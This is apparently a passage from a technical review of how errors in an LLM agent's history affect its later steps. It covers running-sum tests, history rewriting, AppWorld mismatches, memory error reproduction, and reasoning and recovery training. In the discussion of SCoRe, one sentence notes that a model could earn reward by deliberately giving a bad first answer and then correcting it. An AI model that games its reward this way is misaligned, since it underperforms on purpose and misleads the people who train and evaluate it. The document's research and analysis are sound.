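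Every pair of errors in this analysis begins with a recovery. There is no comparison with later errors that followed an unrecovered one, so the agent may simply have made the kind of error that it was always able to fix. Suppose there are two equally common types of error. Agents recover from easy ones 91% of the time and from hard ones 32% of the time, whatever happened before. Among pairs of the same type that begin with a recovery, the agent recovers from the later error in

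(0.91² + 0.32²) / (0.91 + 0.32) = 76%

of cases. If the types differ and either order is equally common, the figure is

(2 × 0.91 × 0.32) / (0.91 + 0.32) = 47%.

These invented rates reproduce both results almost exactly, although the agents in the example learn nothing. An earlier recovery mostly shows that the error was easy to recover from, and if the next error is of the same type, it is probably easy too.

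The way the paper counts errors and pairs adds to the problem. Ten failed attempts at the same thing count as one unrecovered error, while fixing an error and making it again counts as two errors. The paper also pairs each recovered error with every later error in the run. An agent that makes and fixes five errors of the same type therefore contributes ten successful pairs, while an agent that fixes one such error but not the next contributes one unsuccessful pair. Together, they have a success rate of 91% (10 of 11 pairs), although they recovered from only 80% of the errors that followed an earlier one (four of five).

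Agents also recovered quickly from repeated errors. When an agent fixed two errors of the same type, the later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of cases, compared with 52.5% when the types differed. These figures include ties, which are common when many recoveries take only a step or two, and most common when the two errors are alike.

Duan and colleagues measure how often agents fix errors that have already happened, while self-conditioning concerns how often new errors occur. An agent could make more errors because of its history and still fix most of them, so the 76.0% does not contradict self-conditioning. To test whether an earlier recovery helps with a later error, one could stop runs when the later error occurs and continue each run from two versions of its history, one with the earlier error and its repair and one with neutral steps of the same length.

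## What changes when errors are removed from the history

If past errors in the context cause new ones, removing the old errors should improve the agent's later work. Removing them therefore tests whether they are a cause, but the results can be hard to interpret because deleting a mistake also shortens the context and takes away information, and it doesn't undo the mistake's effects on files or data.

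### A shorter history in the running sum

Sinha and colleagues tried a simple form of removal in their running-sum task: a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context and drops all earlier ones, right or wrong. Gemma3-12B performed significantly better as the window got smaller.

The task permits this because the new total depends only on the previous total and the new word, so the model needs only the last turn and the dictionary. Most agent tasks are different. A coding agent, for example, may need at step 90 something it read at step 2.

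The researchers reason that a smaller window shows the model fewer of its own failures. But a smaller window also gives the model less to read, which reduces long-context degradation, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

The reported gain is in "performance", which could mean either task accuracy or turn accuracy. If it means task accuracy, removing errors cannot explain the gain, because a run that has not yet failed has no errors in its history to remove. The gain would have to come from the shorter context. If it means turn accuracy, removing errors and shortening the context could both contribute. The error-injection experiment is better evidence that past errors do harm, because it kept the number of turns fixed.

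A sliding window removes old mistakes from the history but doesn't correct their effects on later turns. Suppose a running total became 3 too high at turn 10. When turn 10 drops out of the window, the latest total is still 3 too high, and the model continues from there.

### Deleting a failed call

Gumaan tested removing errors from the history in his simulated office, this time letting the model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own actions. It attempted 24 tasks with up to six steps each, always choosing the most likely token. The table shows the results of varying what the model read after a failed call. An exact repeat is a failed action identical to an earlier failed action in the same run, and a loop is a run that used all its steps and repeated an action.

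| What the model read after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that were exact repeats | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| A description of the failure in place of the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Nothing, because the failed step was deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |

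Deleting the failed step made repetition much worse. The 80% repeat rate is close to the highest possible, since the first failure in a run can't be a repeat. A run of six identical failures has five repeats, or 83%.

This seems to conflict with Gumaan's other finding, that a failed call in the context makes a model more likely to write the same call again. But in that earlier test, fixed rules produced the failed calls, and no model would have written one as its first choice. In the free runs, the failed call was the model's own first choice, so when deleting the failed step restored the earlier context, the model made the same choice again.

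Removing an error from the history, or replacing the call with a description, therefore doesn't remove whatever led to the error. In a further version, Gumaan combined the description with software that stopped the model from completing any call that had already failed. The software still had to block calls about half as often as when the context contained the call itself, so the model was generating the same wrong call again without a copy of it in the context.

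The result is limited because the model is tiny and random sampling might have let it write a different call after the deletion. The model also didn't solve more tasks when it repeated itself less. It solved 10 with the standard history and 8 each with the deletion and the description, a difference that could be chance. In 18% of its actions, it wrote ordinary prose where the software expected a call, which no change to the history would fix.

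### The record and the world

Gumaan changed only what the model read. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, also consider the effects of the agent's past actions. In their terms, the record is everything the agent reads: the task, its past actions, the replies it received and its reasoning. The world is the actual state of the files, databases or other data its actions affect.

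In the shop example, the faulty comparison in the grouping function is part of the world, while the plan, the message that the file has been saved and the failed test are part of the record.

Pakhomov and colleagues stopped runs partway through and saved an exact copy of the world. To study the effects of the record and the world separately, they then changed one or the other and let a model continue from that point. They could restart from the same point repeatedly, so differences between tasks could not explain the results.

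### A note beside the error or a corrected action

Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills the empty squares of a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, using tools to find out which entry belongs in each. The researchers took 319 runs, each about two-thirds complete, in which the agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued every run from four versions of the record, for up to 24 more steps.

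In one run, the agent had entered C1795 in a square where C4801 was correct. The table shows how the versions differed in this case and gives results averaged over all 319 runs and both models. The grid held the wrong value in every version. Recovery is measured on the next few unsolved squares, usually three, as the share that held the right value at the end. Those squares included the one with the known error in 272 of the 319 runs.

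| Version | What the model read about the square | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Original record | The agent entered C1795 | 50.1% |
| Neutral note | The same, followed by a note with no information about the task | 50.6% |
| Truthful note | The same, followed by a note that C4801 is correct and C1795 is still in the grid | 65.8% |
| Rewritten action | The agent entered C4801 | 43.7% |

The neutral note had the same length and position as the truthful one, and both appeared as user messages. The neutral note's effect was too small to distinguish from zero, so adding a message does not by itself explain the truthful note's benefit. Pakhomov and colleagues also padded the original and rewritten records to equal length. The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 points over the neutral note, while the rewritten action lowered it by 6.4 points compared with the original record. The two effects differ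 by 21.6 points (95% confidence interval 18.2 to 25.1).

The model did worse with the rewritten action than with the original, even though the rewritten action contained the right value. If it were simply copying values from its context, it should have done better. One explanation is that the model treats the record as a list of finished work and does not return to a square that seems to be done. But only 2.3 of the 6.4 points were lost on the rewritten square, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the rest, which were lost on other squares.

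If self-conditioning occurs, we would expect a small gain on the other squares, because the rewritten record contains one fewer error. The loss does not refute self-conditioning, because the change was very small. In one sampled run, the rewriting altered a single call and its reply in a record of 391 messages, whereas the running-sum experiment changed many answers at once.

Of the runs with the rewritten action, 80% used all 24 steps, as did 60% of those with the truthful note. But the step limit did not create the gap, which was already 26 points after six steps, when more than 92% of the runs in every version were still going.

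### What makes a correction useful

The truthful note identifies the wrong entry and gives the right one. Pakhomov and colleagues tested these two parts separately in another set of runs. A note that only identified the wrong entry had no clear effect compared with a neutral note. A note that only gave the right value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the original record, compared with 16.5 points for the full note. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning the right value, which the researchers took from the benchmark's answer key but a real agent would have to find.

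The benefit was also mostly local, since 11.6 of the 15.2 points came from the square that the note named. In the 47 runs where recovery did not include that square, the note lowered Claude Sonnet 5's recovery by 10.6 points and raised GPT-5.5's by 7.8.

Some hints help even when they contain no correction. In *REFLECT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) added hints to agents' own records. Pakhomov and colleagues report that the agents' correction accuracy in that study was 35.6% with no hint, 46.3% with a placebo hint and 78.7% with a correct hint. The placebo accounts for 10.7 of the 43.1 points gained, or about a quarter. Without the placebo comparison, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the hint's content.

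*REFLECT* also describes a way to test a suspected error in a failed run, by replaying the run with a correction for that error and checking whether the outcome changes. If it does, the correction was enough to rescue the run. This does not show that the error caused the failure by remaining in the context, because the correction also adds information and may prevent damage to the agent's environment.

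The comparison on AgentCE-Bench also does not isolate the effect of telling the truth. The note came from a user, left the wrong entry visible and made it clear that work remained. The rewritten action differed in all three respects. Tsui found that models often correct a user's error more readily than their own, and this alone could favour the note. Testing a false note and a truthful change to the agent's own action would help to separate these causes.

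### Repairing the grid as well

If the rewritten action did harm only because it disagreed with the grid, the harm should disappear once the grid is repaired too. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this on the same 319 runs and added a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how rewriting the action changed recovery, in percentage points.

| Model | Grid still wrong | Grid repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −6.0 | −5.5 |
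| Claude Sonnet 5 | −5.1 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −11.6 | −7.5 |

For Claude Sonnet 5, the harm disappeared, leaving a change too small to distinguish from zero. Both GPT models still did worse with the rewritten action, even though it now agreed with the grid, so a mismatch between the recorded action and the grid does not fully explain the harm on this benchmark. Averaged over GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, repairing the grid changed the effect of the rewriting by 3.9 points. The interval runs from 0.6 to 7.2, so the true difference may be below the 3-point threshold the researchers set in advance.

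### A success message for a missing write

The second experiment gives stronger evidence that the world matters. It used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday applications such as email, in which an agent writes Python code to carry out a user's request. The test works like this:

1. GPT-5.5 works on a task until it first succeeds in changing the application's data, for example by saving a draft email.
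2. The researchers stop the run and save the database as it was before and after this write.
3. They either keep the original success message or replace it with an error message, which tells the agent that the operation did not take effect and no data changed.
4. They restore one of the two databases, so that the write is either absent or present, and let a model finish the task.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each did this twice for every combination in 65 kinds of task, for a total of 1,040 runs. The table shows the share of runs in which the model completed the whole task.

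| Message in the record | Write absent | Write present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.46% | 48.85% |
| Failure | 45.38% | 38.46% |

A success message lowered task success by about 17 points when the write was absent and raised it by about 10 when the write was present. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

(48.85 − 38.46) − (28.46 − 45.38) = 10.39 + 16.92 = 27.31 points.

The 97.5% confidence interval runs from 14.2 to 41.5 points. On average, the models completed 47.1% of tasks after a true message and 33.5% after a false one, a difference of 13.7 points, which is half the interaction. An analysis that ignored which database was used would have missed this almost entirely, because the success message lowered task success by only about 3 points when averaged over both databases.

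After a success message, the models sent the same request again in 53% of runs when the write was absent, compared with 10% when it was present. So they had often found that something was missing, or at least acted as if they had.

A false report of failure can instead lead an agent to repeat an action that worked. In 40 of the 65 kinds of task, the write had added an entry to the database. When the entry was present but the message reported failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added a second copy in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true success message. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 19% and 11%.

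The four versions of each task had identical records except for this one message, so the length of the history cannot explain the interaction. But the success and failure messages also differed in other ways. Only the failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed, which may have encouraged the models to repeat the write. The success message sometimes contained an identifier, such as a draft number, even when the write was absent and the draft did not exist.

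The researchers repeated the test with six more models. The interaction was clearly positive for six of the eight models at the 97.5% level, and for all but GPT-4o-mini at the 95% level.

### Another model's mistakes

Most of the models in these experiments continued runs that another model had started. On AgentCE-Bench, the histories came from Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. On AppWorld, all eight models continued runs started by GPT-5.5, so only GPT-5.5 was continuing its own work.

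The experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues apply most directly to one model taking over another's work. This could matter because a model that did not make a mistake may be less likely to make it when it starts afresh. In Gumaan's test, by contrast, deletion returned the model to a choice it had already got wrong. Pakhomov and colleagues also tested single changes that they had designed, not a system that rewrites a whole history.

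These experiments do not show how often the record differs from the actual state of the environment in ordinary use. On AppWorld, all 72 successful writes in the original attempts had taken effect, so the researchers had to create every mismatch. On AgentCE-Bench, agents declared 1,074 of the original runs finished. In 393 of these, the grid still held a wrong value that the agent had entered and the environment had accepted.

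A technical fault kept the analysis program planned for AppWorld from ever running, so the researchers used a replacement that followed the same plan. A second, independently written program gave the same results.

### Errors that return from stored runs

Some agents keep a memory from one task to the next, so an error can influence work long after the run in which it occurred. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that store records of earlier runs, rules inferred from those runs, or both. They argue that deleting a faulty rule may not be enough, because records of the runs that followed it remain in memory. A model that later draws lessons from those records may infer the same rule again. They call this error reproduction.

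Suppose the agent in Berlin stores the rule "order files use local time". It then works for a second shop and treats that shop's times as local too. Someone deletes the rule. When a model next reviews the stored runs, it finds a run in which the agent treated times as local, and it may write the rule again.

Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of memory on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (science tasks in a text-based simulation), using three models. The table shows success rates on new tasks for two of them. In the last column, the agent stored only its runs and their outcomes. It could derive guidance from them for each task, but discarded the guidance afterwards.

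| Model and benchmark | Stored runs | Stored runs and rules | Stored runs, temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |

Storing rules as well as runs gave a lower average than storing runs alone in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, though some of the differences were small. Temporary guidance gave a higher average than storing runs alone in all nine. Rules inferred from past runs can therefore help, at least when the agent makes them for the current task.

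These results do not establish that stored errors led to new ones. The stored rules may simply have been too general, or they may have taken up context space that useful examples could have filled. The temporary method also chose among several ways of using past runs, which may account for some of its advantage. Wang and colleagues claim only to have found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with errors being reproduced. This could also happen under their own method, because faulty guidance can still affect a run that the agent then stores.

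### When a recorded error misleads

A recorded error is most likely to mislead a model when it does harm only through its text, which the model can copy or build on. A wrong draft solution to a mathematics problem, for example, changes nothing outside the context, and filtering out its faulty parts sometimes restored full accuracy. The record of an error is needed when the error's effects persist outside the context, or when nothing else would lead the model to choose differently.

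The history in the shop example contains both kinds. The assumption that the times are Berlin times exists only as text, and removing it from the plan would not make any file wrong. But the agent might make the same assumption again, because the request still doesn't specify the time zone.

The faulty edit is in the file as well as in the history. If it were removed from the history, the agent would see only the code it read at turn 2 and might plan its next edit for a version of the function that no longer exists.

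The failed test also records an error, but it is the agent's only evidence that the times are in UTC. If someone deleted it along with the edit, the agent would have no reason to doubt its plan until it ran the tests again.

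## Whether larger models and reasoning training resist

Larger models do much better on long tasks but still react to past errors in their context. Reasoning before answering removed this reaction in one experiment, but models trained to reason did badly in others. These findings matter because many of the models in the controlled experiments are small or out of date, and the problem would fade if developers replaced them with models that did not react to errors.

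### Larger models in the running sum

In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, larger models completed many more turns before their first mistake, even though all but the two smallest were equally good at the first turn. The researchers suggest that a larger model may contain several internal routes to the same result, so an error in one matters less. They tried to imitate this by having Gemma3-12B answer each turn several times and taking the most common answer. Voting helped only slightly and did not make it as reliable as a larger model.

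The researchers also tested three models with more than 200 billion parameters, all without reasoning: Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. After an error-free history, all three had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100, so long-context degradation had nearly disappeared over that distance. Their accuracy still fell as the researchers put more wrong answers into the history.

Both results can hold because self-conditioning only begins after the first mistake. The table compares two hypothetical models.

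| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate after an error-free history | 5% | 0.5% |
| Error rate after a faulty history | 15% | 10% |
| Turns completed at even odds of no mistake | about 14 | about 138 |
| Rise in error rate, in percentage points | 10 | 9.5 |
| Rise in error rate, as a multiple | 3 times | 20 times |

The larger model can do tasks ten times as long but still gets much worse after errors. Whether errors affect it more than they affect the smaller model depends on the measure. According to a figure caption in an early version of the paper, scaling "increases" self-conditioning, but the main text makes only the weaker claim that scaling does not mitigate it. The weaker claim is safer because a model whose score starts near 100% has more room to drop. The researchers also ran the largest models on only 20 to 50 sequences each, so a single answer changes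 the score by 2 to 5 points.

One hypothesis for why size doesn't help here is that larger models are better at predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and after a faulty history, that continuation may contain another error.

### Larger models and wrong drafts

Cheng and colleagues' contextual-drag experiments include a smaller and a larger reasoning model from each of three families. The table shows their scores averaged over the eight tasks, weighted equally.

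| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Points lost | Share of starting accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.0 | 24.2 | 31.8 | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.9 | 50.4 | 16.5 | 25% |
| Nemotron-7B | 59.3 | 42.0 | 17.4 | 29% |
| Nemotron-32B | 74.4 | 54.9 | 19.5 | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.3 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.4 | 39.7 | 21.6 | 35% |

GPT-OSS-120B lost about half as many points as GPT-OSS-20B. In the Nemotron and Qwen3 families, size made little difference in points, though the larger model lost a smaller share of its starting accuracy. Cheng and colleagues conclude that size does not substantially reduce contextual drag, which is fair for Nemotron and Qwen3 but understates the difference between the two GPT-OSS models. However, the GPT-OSS comparison is flawed because GPT-OSS-120B was among the models that supplied the drafts on five of the eight tasks, while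 GPT-OSS-20B was given only other models' drafts.

GPT-5 and the two Gemini models lost between 1.7 and 3.2 points on average on the contest problems. This does not show that larger models resist better, because the developers have not published the models' sizes and trained them differently. The problems were also easier for these models. The researchers chose questions that the best open models sometimes got wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 91% to 99% of them without a draft. A model that almost always finds the answer on its own may rely little on a draft.

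Results from Nam and colleagues suggest that a problem's difficulty affects how often some models solve it after seeing wrong answers. They compared how often a model solved each geometry problem normally and how often it did so after two wrong answers in the conversation. The rank correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the problems these models normally solved most often tended to remain the ones they solved most often after the wrong answers. For GPT-4.1 it was only 0.13. Testing whether frontier models resist wrong drafts would require problems near the limit of their ability.

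### Qwen3 with reasoning switched on

Sinha and colleagues tested the same Qwen3 models on the running sum with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable regardless of the share of wrong answers in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The abstract of the paper's first version said that recent thinking models "do not self-condition". Later versions say that thinking "mitigates" self-conditioning, although the main text still says "fixes". "Mitigates" is the better word because the result comes from one model family on one task.

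Reasoning also makes the first error less likely. The researchers measured how many words a model could process in a single turn and still give the right sum at least 80% of the time. Models that answered without reasoning, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, handled at most six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. An agent that seldom makes mistakes has few in its history, which helps even if it would react badly to them.

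The researchers read the Qwen3 models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to answers from earlier turns. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of a correct turn, which counts a full recount as wrong if the previous total was wrong. Under that definition, a model that always started over would score close to zero if every earlier answer were wrong.

Two explanations are possible. The models may have taken the last total from the history without discussing it, in which case they carried an old error forward without adding new ones. Or the scoring may have compared answers with the true total, in which case the models recovered from the error, but the falling scores of the models without reasoning would then be weaker evidence of self-conditioning. The difference matters for an agent because it needs to recover from the old error to finish its task.

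### Training or the removal of earlier reasoning

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the stability of the Qwen3 reasoning models. One is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving the task, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever is in the context. The other is that the software deleted the model's reasoning from the context after each turn and kept only the answers, so the model may have approached each new turn more independently.

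The experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning training from that of thinking step by step, because switching reasoning on introduces both at once. The researchers also tested Gemma3 models that had no reasoning training but were told to think step by step. Together, the tests cover three of the four possible combinations of reasoning training and step-by-step thinking.

| Model | Earlier reasoning deleted | Earlier reasoning kept |
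|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, trained to reason | Accuracy stable after errors | Not tested |
| Gemma3, told to think step by step | Stops reasoning after a few turns | Accuracy falls after errors |

The Gemma3 result shows that writing out reasoning is not enough by itself. The researchers used a program to generate faulty reasoning for the wrong answers, because correct reasoning followed by a wrong total would have confused the models in a different way. They consider the setup too complicated for firm conclusions, since an error can enter when the model looks up a number or when it adds. The most informative missing test would leave Qwen3's faulty reasoning in place. If Qwen3 stayed stable, the training would be the more likely explanation.

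Cheng and colleagues also deleted the hidden reasoning from their drafts and kept only the written solutions. Qwen3-32B still lost more than a third of its accuracy, so deleting the reasoning did not protect the model when it retried the same problem. This evidence is partial, though, because a written solution still contains steps, unlike a bare total.

Reinforcement learning does not guarantee protection either. When Nam and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on prompts without wrong answers, its accuracy on school science questions with a wrong suggestion from the user fell from 71.6% to 14.4%. When the training prompts included wrong answers, accuracy rose to 91.5%. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy improved under both methods, from 57.0% to 67.5% without wrong answers in training and to 87.3% with them. Rewarding success can therefore make a small model more dependent on its context if following the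 context never reduced its reward during training.

The practical effect of deleting reasoning depends on how agents handle their earlier reasoning. Codex and the ReAct loop both keep it in the context, so an agent may still be reading the reasoning from its first steps after a hundred tool calls.

The stable Qwen3 result may therefore not carry over to agents that keep their reasoning in context. If the agent in Berlin reasons at turn 1 that the order times must be local, that argument is still in its context when it reads the failed test at turn 4, and the argument may be more persuasive than a one-line plan. Keeping the reasoning could also help, because it may record that the time zone was only a guess. None of the work discussed here compares keeping the reasoning with discarding it on the same run.

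### New steps and second attempts

With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B resisted wrong totals in the running-sum experiment but not a wrong draft in the contextual-drag experiments. These results seem to conflict. The table lists them with others from reasoning models.

| Model | Task after the error | Form of the error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | A new step | Bare totals from up to 99 turns | No loss |
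| Qwen3-32B | The same problem | One full written solution | Large losses on most tasks |
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | The same problem | One full written solution | Small losses |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same problem | A bare wrong answer, given twice | Fell from 64.9% to 38.1% |

Nam and colleagues' Gemini 2.5 Pro result, in the last row, suggests that a bare answer can mislead a reasoning model even without a detailed wrong argument. The bare answers did more harm than full solutions did on Cheng and colleagues' contest problems, where the same model lost at most 5 points after one solution and 7.5 after two. Either of two differences could explain this. Nam and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 2,048 tokens, which may not have been enough to work out the geometry problems again. They also didn't tell the model in the prompt to check the earlier answer.

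Whether the old error offers an answer to the current question may explain the results better. In the running sum, the total from turn 60 is no use at turn 100, because the model needs at most the latest total. A failed attempt at the same problem ends in an answer that the model could simply accept. This explanation fits all four rows if frontier models are also better at rejecting such an answer, but it rests on comparing studies that differ in many other ways.

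One difference between the tasks is difficulty. A reasoning model can add two numbers with near certainty, so it has little need to rely on its history. The contest problems were hard enough that even the best open models sometimes failed them, and a model has more reason to rely on a draft when its own solution is uncertain.

Researchers have tested some of the differences directly. Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers and switched reasoning on and off. Cheng and colleagues varied model size, the number of drafts and whether the drafts were right. They also changed the order of the question and the draft, which helped somewhat but did not restore full accuracy. Models given several drafts could still struggle when most were wrong.

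Neither study held the model and everything else fixed while comparing a new step with a second attempt, or a bare answer with a full solution. An experiment could give Qwen3-32B a contest problem after a wrong attempt at either the same problem or a different one of the same length. Each attempt could appear in full or as an answer alone, with padding to keep the lengths equal. If only attempts at the same problem hurt performance, reasoning would protect an agent that moves on to new work but not one trying to repair a failure.

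### Context that shortens reasoning

Reasoning can protect a model only if the model reasons at length, and a long context can make it stop sooner. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems alone and in three other settings: after a long passage of Shakespeare, as the second question in a conversation about unrelated problems, and as one of two problems in the same message. The problems came from IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond.

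The models usually reasoned much less when the context contained something else. The table gives five examples.

| Model and test | Added context | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with added context | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens with added context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, olympiad | Shakespeare | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B, olympiad | Shakespeare | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
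| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | Shakespeare | 78.3% | 57.6% | 10,762 | 3,711 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPQA | Earlier question | 89.6% | 88.7% | 12,927 | 3,334 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, olympiad | Earlier question | 74.8% | 72.8% | 29,615 | 30,421 |

The abstract's figure of up to 74% shorter reasoning matches the Gemini example, where accuracy fell by less than a point. Shorter reasoning is therefore not always worse, and on easy problems it may just save effort. When two of the models attempted 30 olympiad problems 50 times each, most of the loss in accuracy was on the medium and hard problems.

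Most of the reduction in reasoning came from less checking of answers. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, each preceded by the Shakespeare passage, Qwen3-32B used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer and 36% fewer after reaching it.

To rule out that the model had simply written a different solution with less to check, the researchers took reasoning that it had nearly finished, cut off the last 64 tokens, and let it write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning in 46% of cases with about 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front, and in 21% with no added text. Words such as "wait" and "but" were also rarer with the added text. The reasoning up to the cut was identical, so the added text must have caused the difference. When the researchers asked the model how confident it was in such unfinished reasoning, it gave the highest score in 85% of cases with the Shakespeare passage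 and 41% without it.

They then forced a further check by adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the reasoning on the olympiad problems. This is a fairer test of "Wait" than Tsui's, because many of the answers were already right and the model could change them to wrong ones.

| Model | After Shakespeare | Forced check, passage kept | Forced check, passage removed | Problem alone from the start |
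|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

With the passage still in place, the check led to only about three to five more solved problems out of 400, which could be chance. Once the passage was removed, Gemma 4 recovered most of its loss but Qwen3.5 did not, so the damage may already have been in the reasoning Qwen3.5 had written.

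When a prompt demanded maximum effort, GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 14% more on the olympiad problems both with and without the Shakespeare passage, so it still wrote 51% less with the passage. Its accuracy with the passage fell slightly, from 64.0% to 61.8%.

Fine-tuning Olmo-3-7B on examples with irrelevant text or conversation added did more to restore the length of its reasoning than its accuracy. After 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, the original model's reasoning shrank from 2,671 tokens to 1,611, while the fine-tuned model's shrank only from 2,869 to 2,606. But the fine-tuned model scored 89.8% after that conversation, hardly better than the original's 89.1% and well below the 96.1% it scored with no added context. Shorter reasoning was therefore probably not the main reason for the lost accuracy in this case.

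The added text contained no errors for the model to repeat, and Rodionov and colleagues did not test agents, though they name realistic agent settings as future work. If the effect occurs there, an agent may check its work less late in a long run, when its history has had the most time to accumulate mistakes. The Qwen3 models' stability in the running sum does not rule this out, because that history was quite short and contained only single words and numbers. A test would have to vary the length of the history and the share of errors together, with reasoning turned on.

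### Training a model to recover

Researchers have also trained models specifically to cope with earlier errors. An influential early method is SCoRe, from Kumar and colleagues' 2024 paper *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model attempts a problem twice, and its first attempt stays in context for the second. As Nam and colleagues describe it, the method rewards the model for improving on its first attempt and keeps its first attempts close to what the original model would have written. Without that second constraint, the model could earn the reward by giving a bad first answer and then correcting it.

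SCoRe uses errors that the model makes itself during training. Nam and colleagues instead trained models with artificial wrong answers, presented either as the assistant's earlier replies or as a user's suggestion. They compared this method with ordinary training on three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters.

The paper reports that, relative to ordinary training, the new method raised accuracy by 43% after the assistant's errors and by 60% after a user's errors. In the paper's table, average accuracy after a user's errors is 32.6% with ordinary training and 52.2% with the new method, which matches the reported 60%. After the assistant's errors, the averages are 40.9% and 56.4%, a gain of 38% rather than the reported 43%. The paper does not explain the difference.

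The new method helped the weakest model, Gemma-2-2B, the most, roughly doubling its average accuracy after the assistant's errors compared with ordinary training. Qwen2.5-3B gained 23% and Qwen3-4B gained 17%. A much larger model might gain less, but the researchers did not train one.

The method helped models less when they faced their own mistakes over repeated attempts at a question. The table shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond with one attempt and with three.

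| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6%, then 15.2% | 20.7%, then 26.8% | 14.1%, then 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.8%, then 36.9% | 29.8%, then 40.9% | 32.3%, then 41.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.4%, then 54.0% | 46.5%, then 53.0% | 45.5%, then 54.0% |

After three attempts, the two Qwen models each scored one percentage point higher than with ordinary training, a difference of about two questions out of 198. Gemma-2-2B scored 8 points higher. On SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, all three models scored within about two points of their ordinarily trained versions.

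Nam and colleagues explain that their training restores the accuracy a model would have had without the wrong answers, but doesn't make it better at solving the problem. Planted errors are often on questions the model could have answered correctly, while its own errors are more often on questions it can't answer, so ignoring its previous attempt leaves it with the same difficulty. Ignoring an earlier attempt also does harm when that attempt was right. When Cheng and colleagues trained their model to start again after a failed draft, it became much worse at using correct drafts.

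### Models released in 2026

Newer models differ in how well they resist errors in earlier context, though the evidence comes mostly from related experiments. In Nam and colleagues' geometry test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only about 5 points after two wrong answers. In Xiao and Yu's search experiment, a user's wrong guess had no clear effect on Claude Opus 5 but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by more than 40 points.

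Pakhomov and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in agent tasks, but they changed only one entry in each history, so their results don't show what happens as errors accumulate. None of the studies discussed here has repeated the running-sum experiment on a model released in 2026. Repeating it would be fairly easy, since a program can generate new sequences and score the answers. Current reasoning models may be too accurate at adding one number per turn for the test to be informative, so each turn would need enough words that the models sometimes make mistakes even with a clean history.
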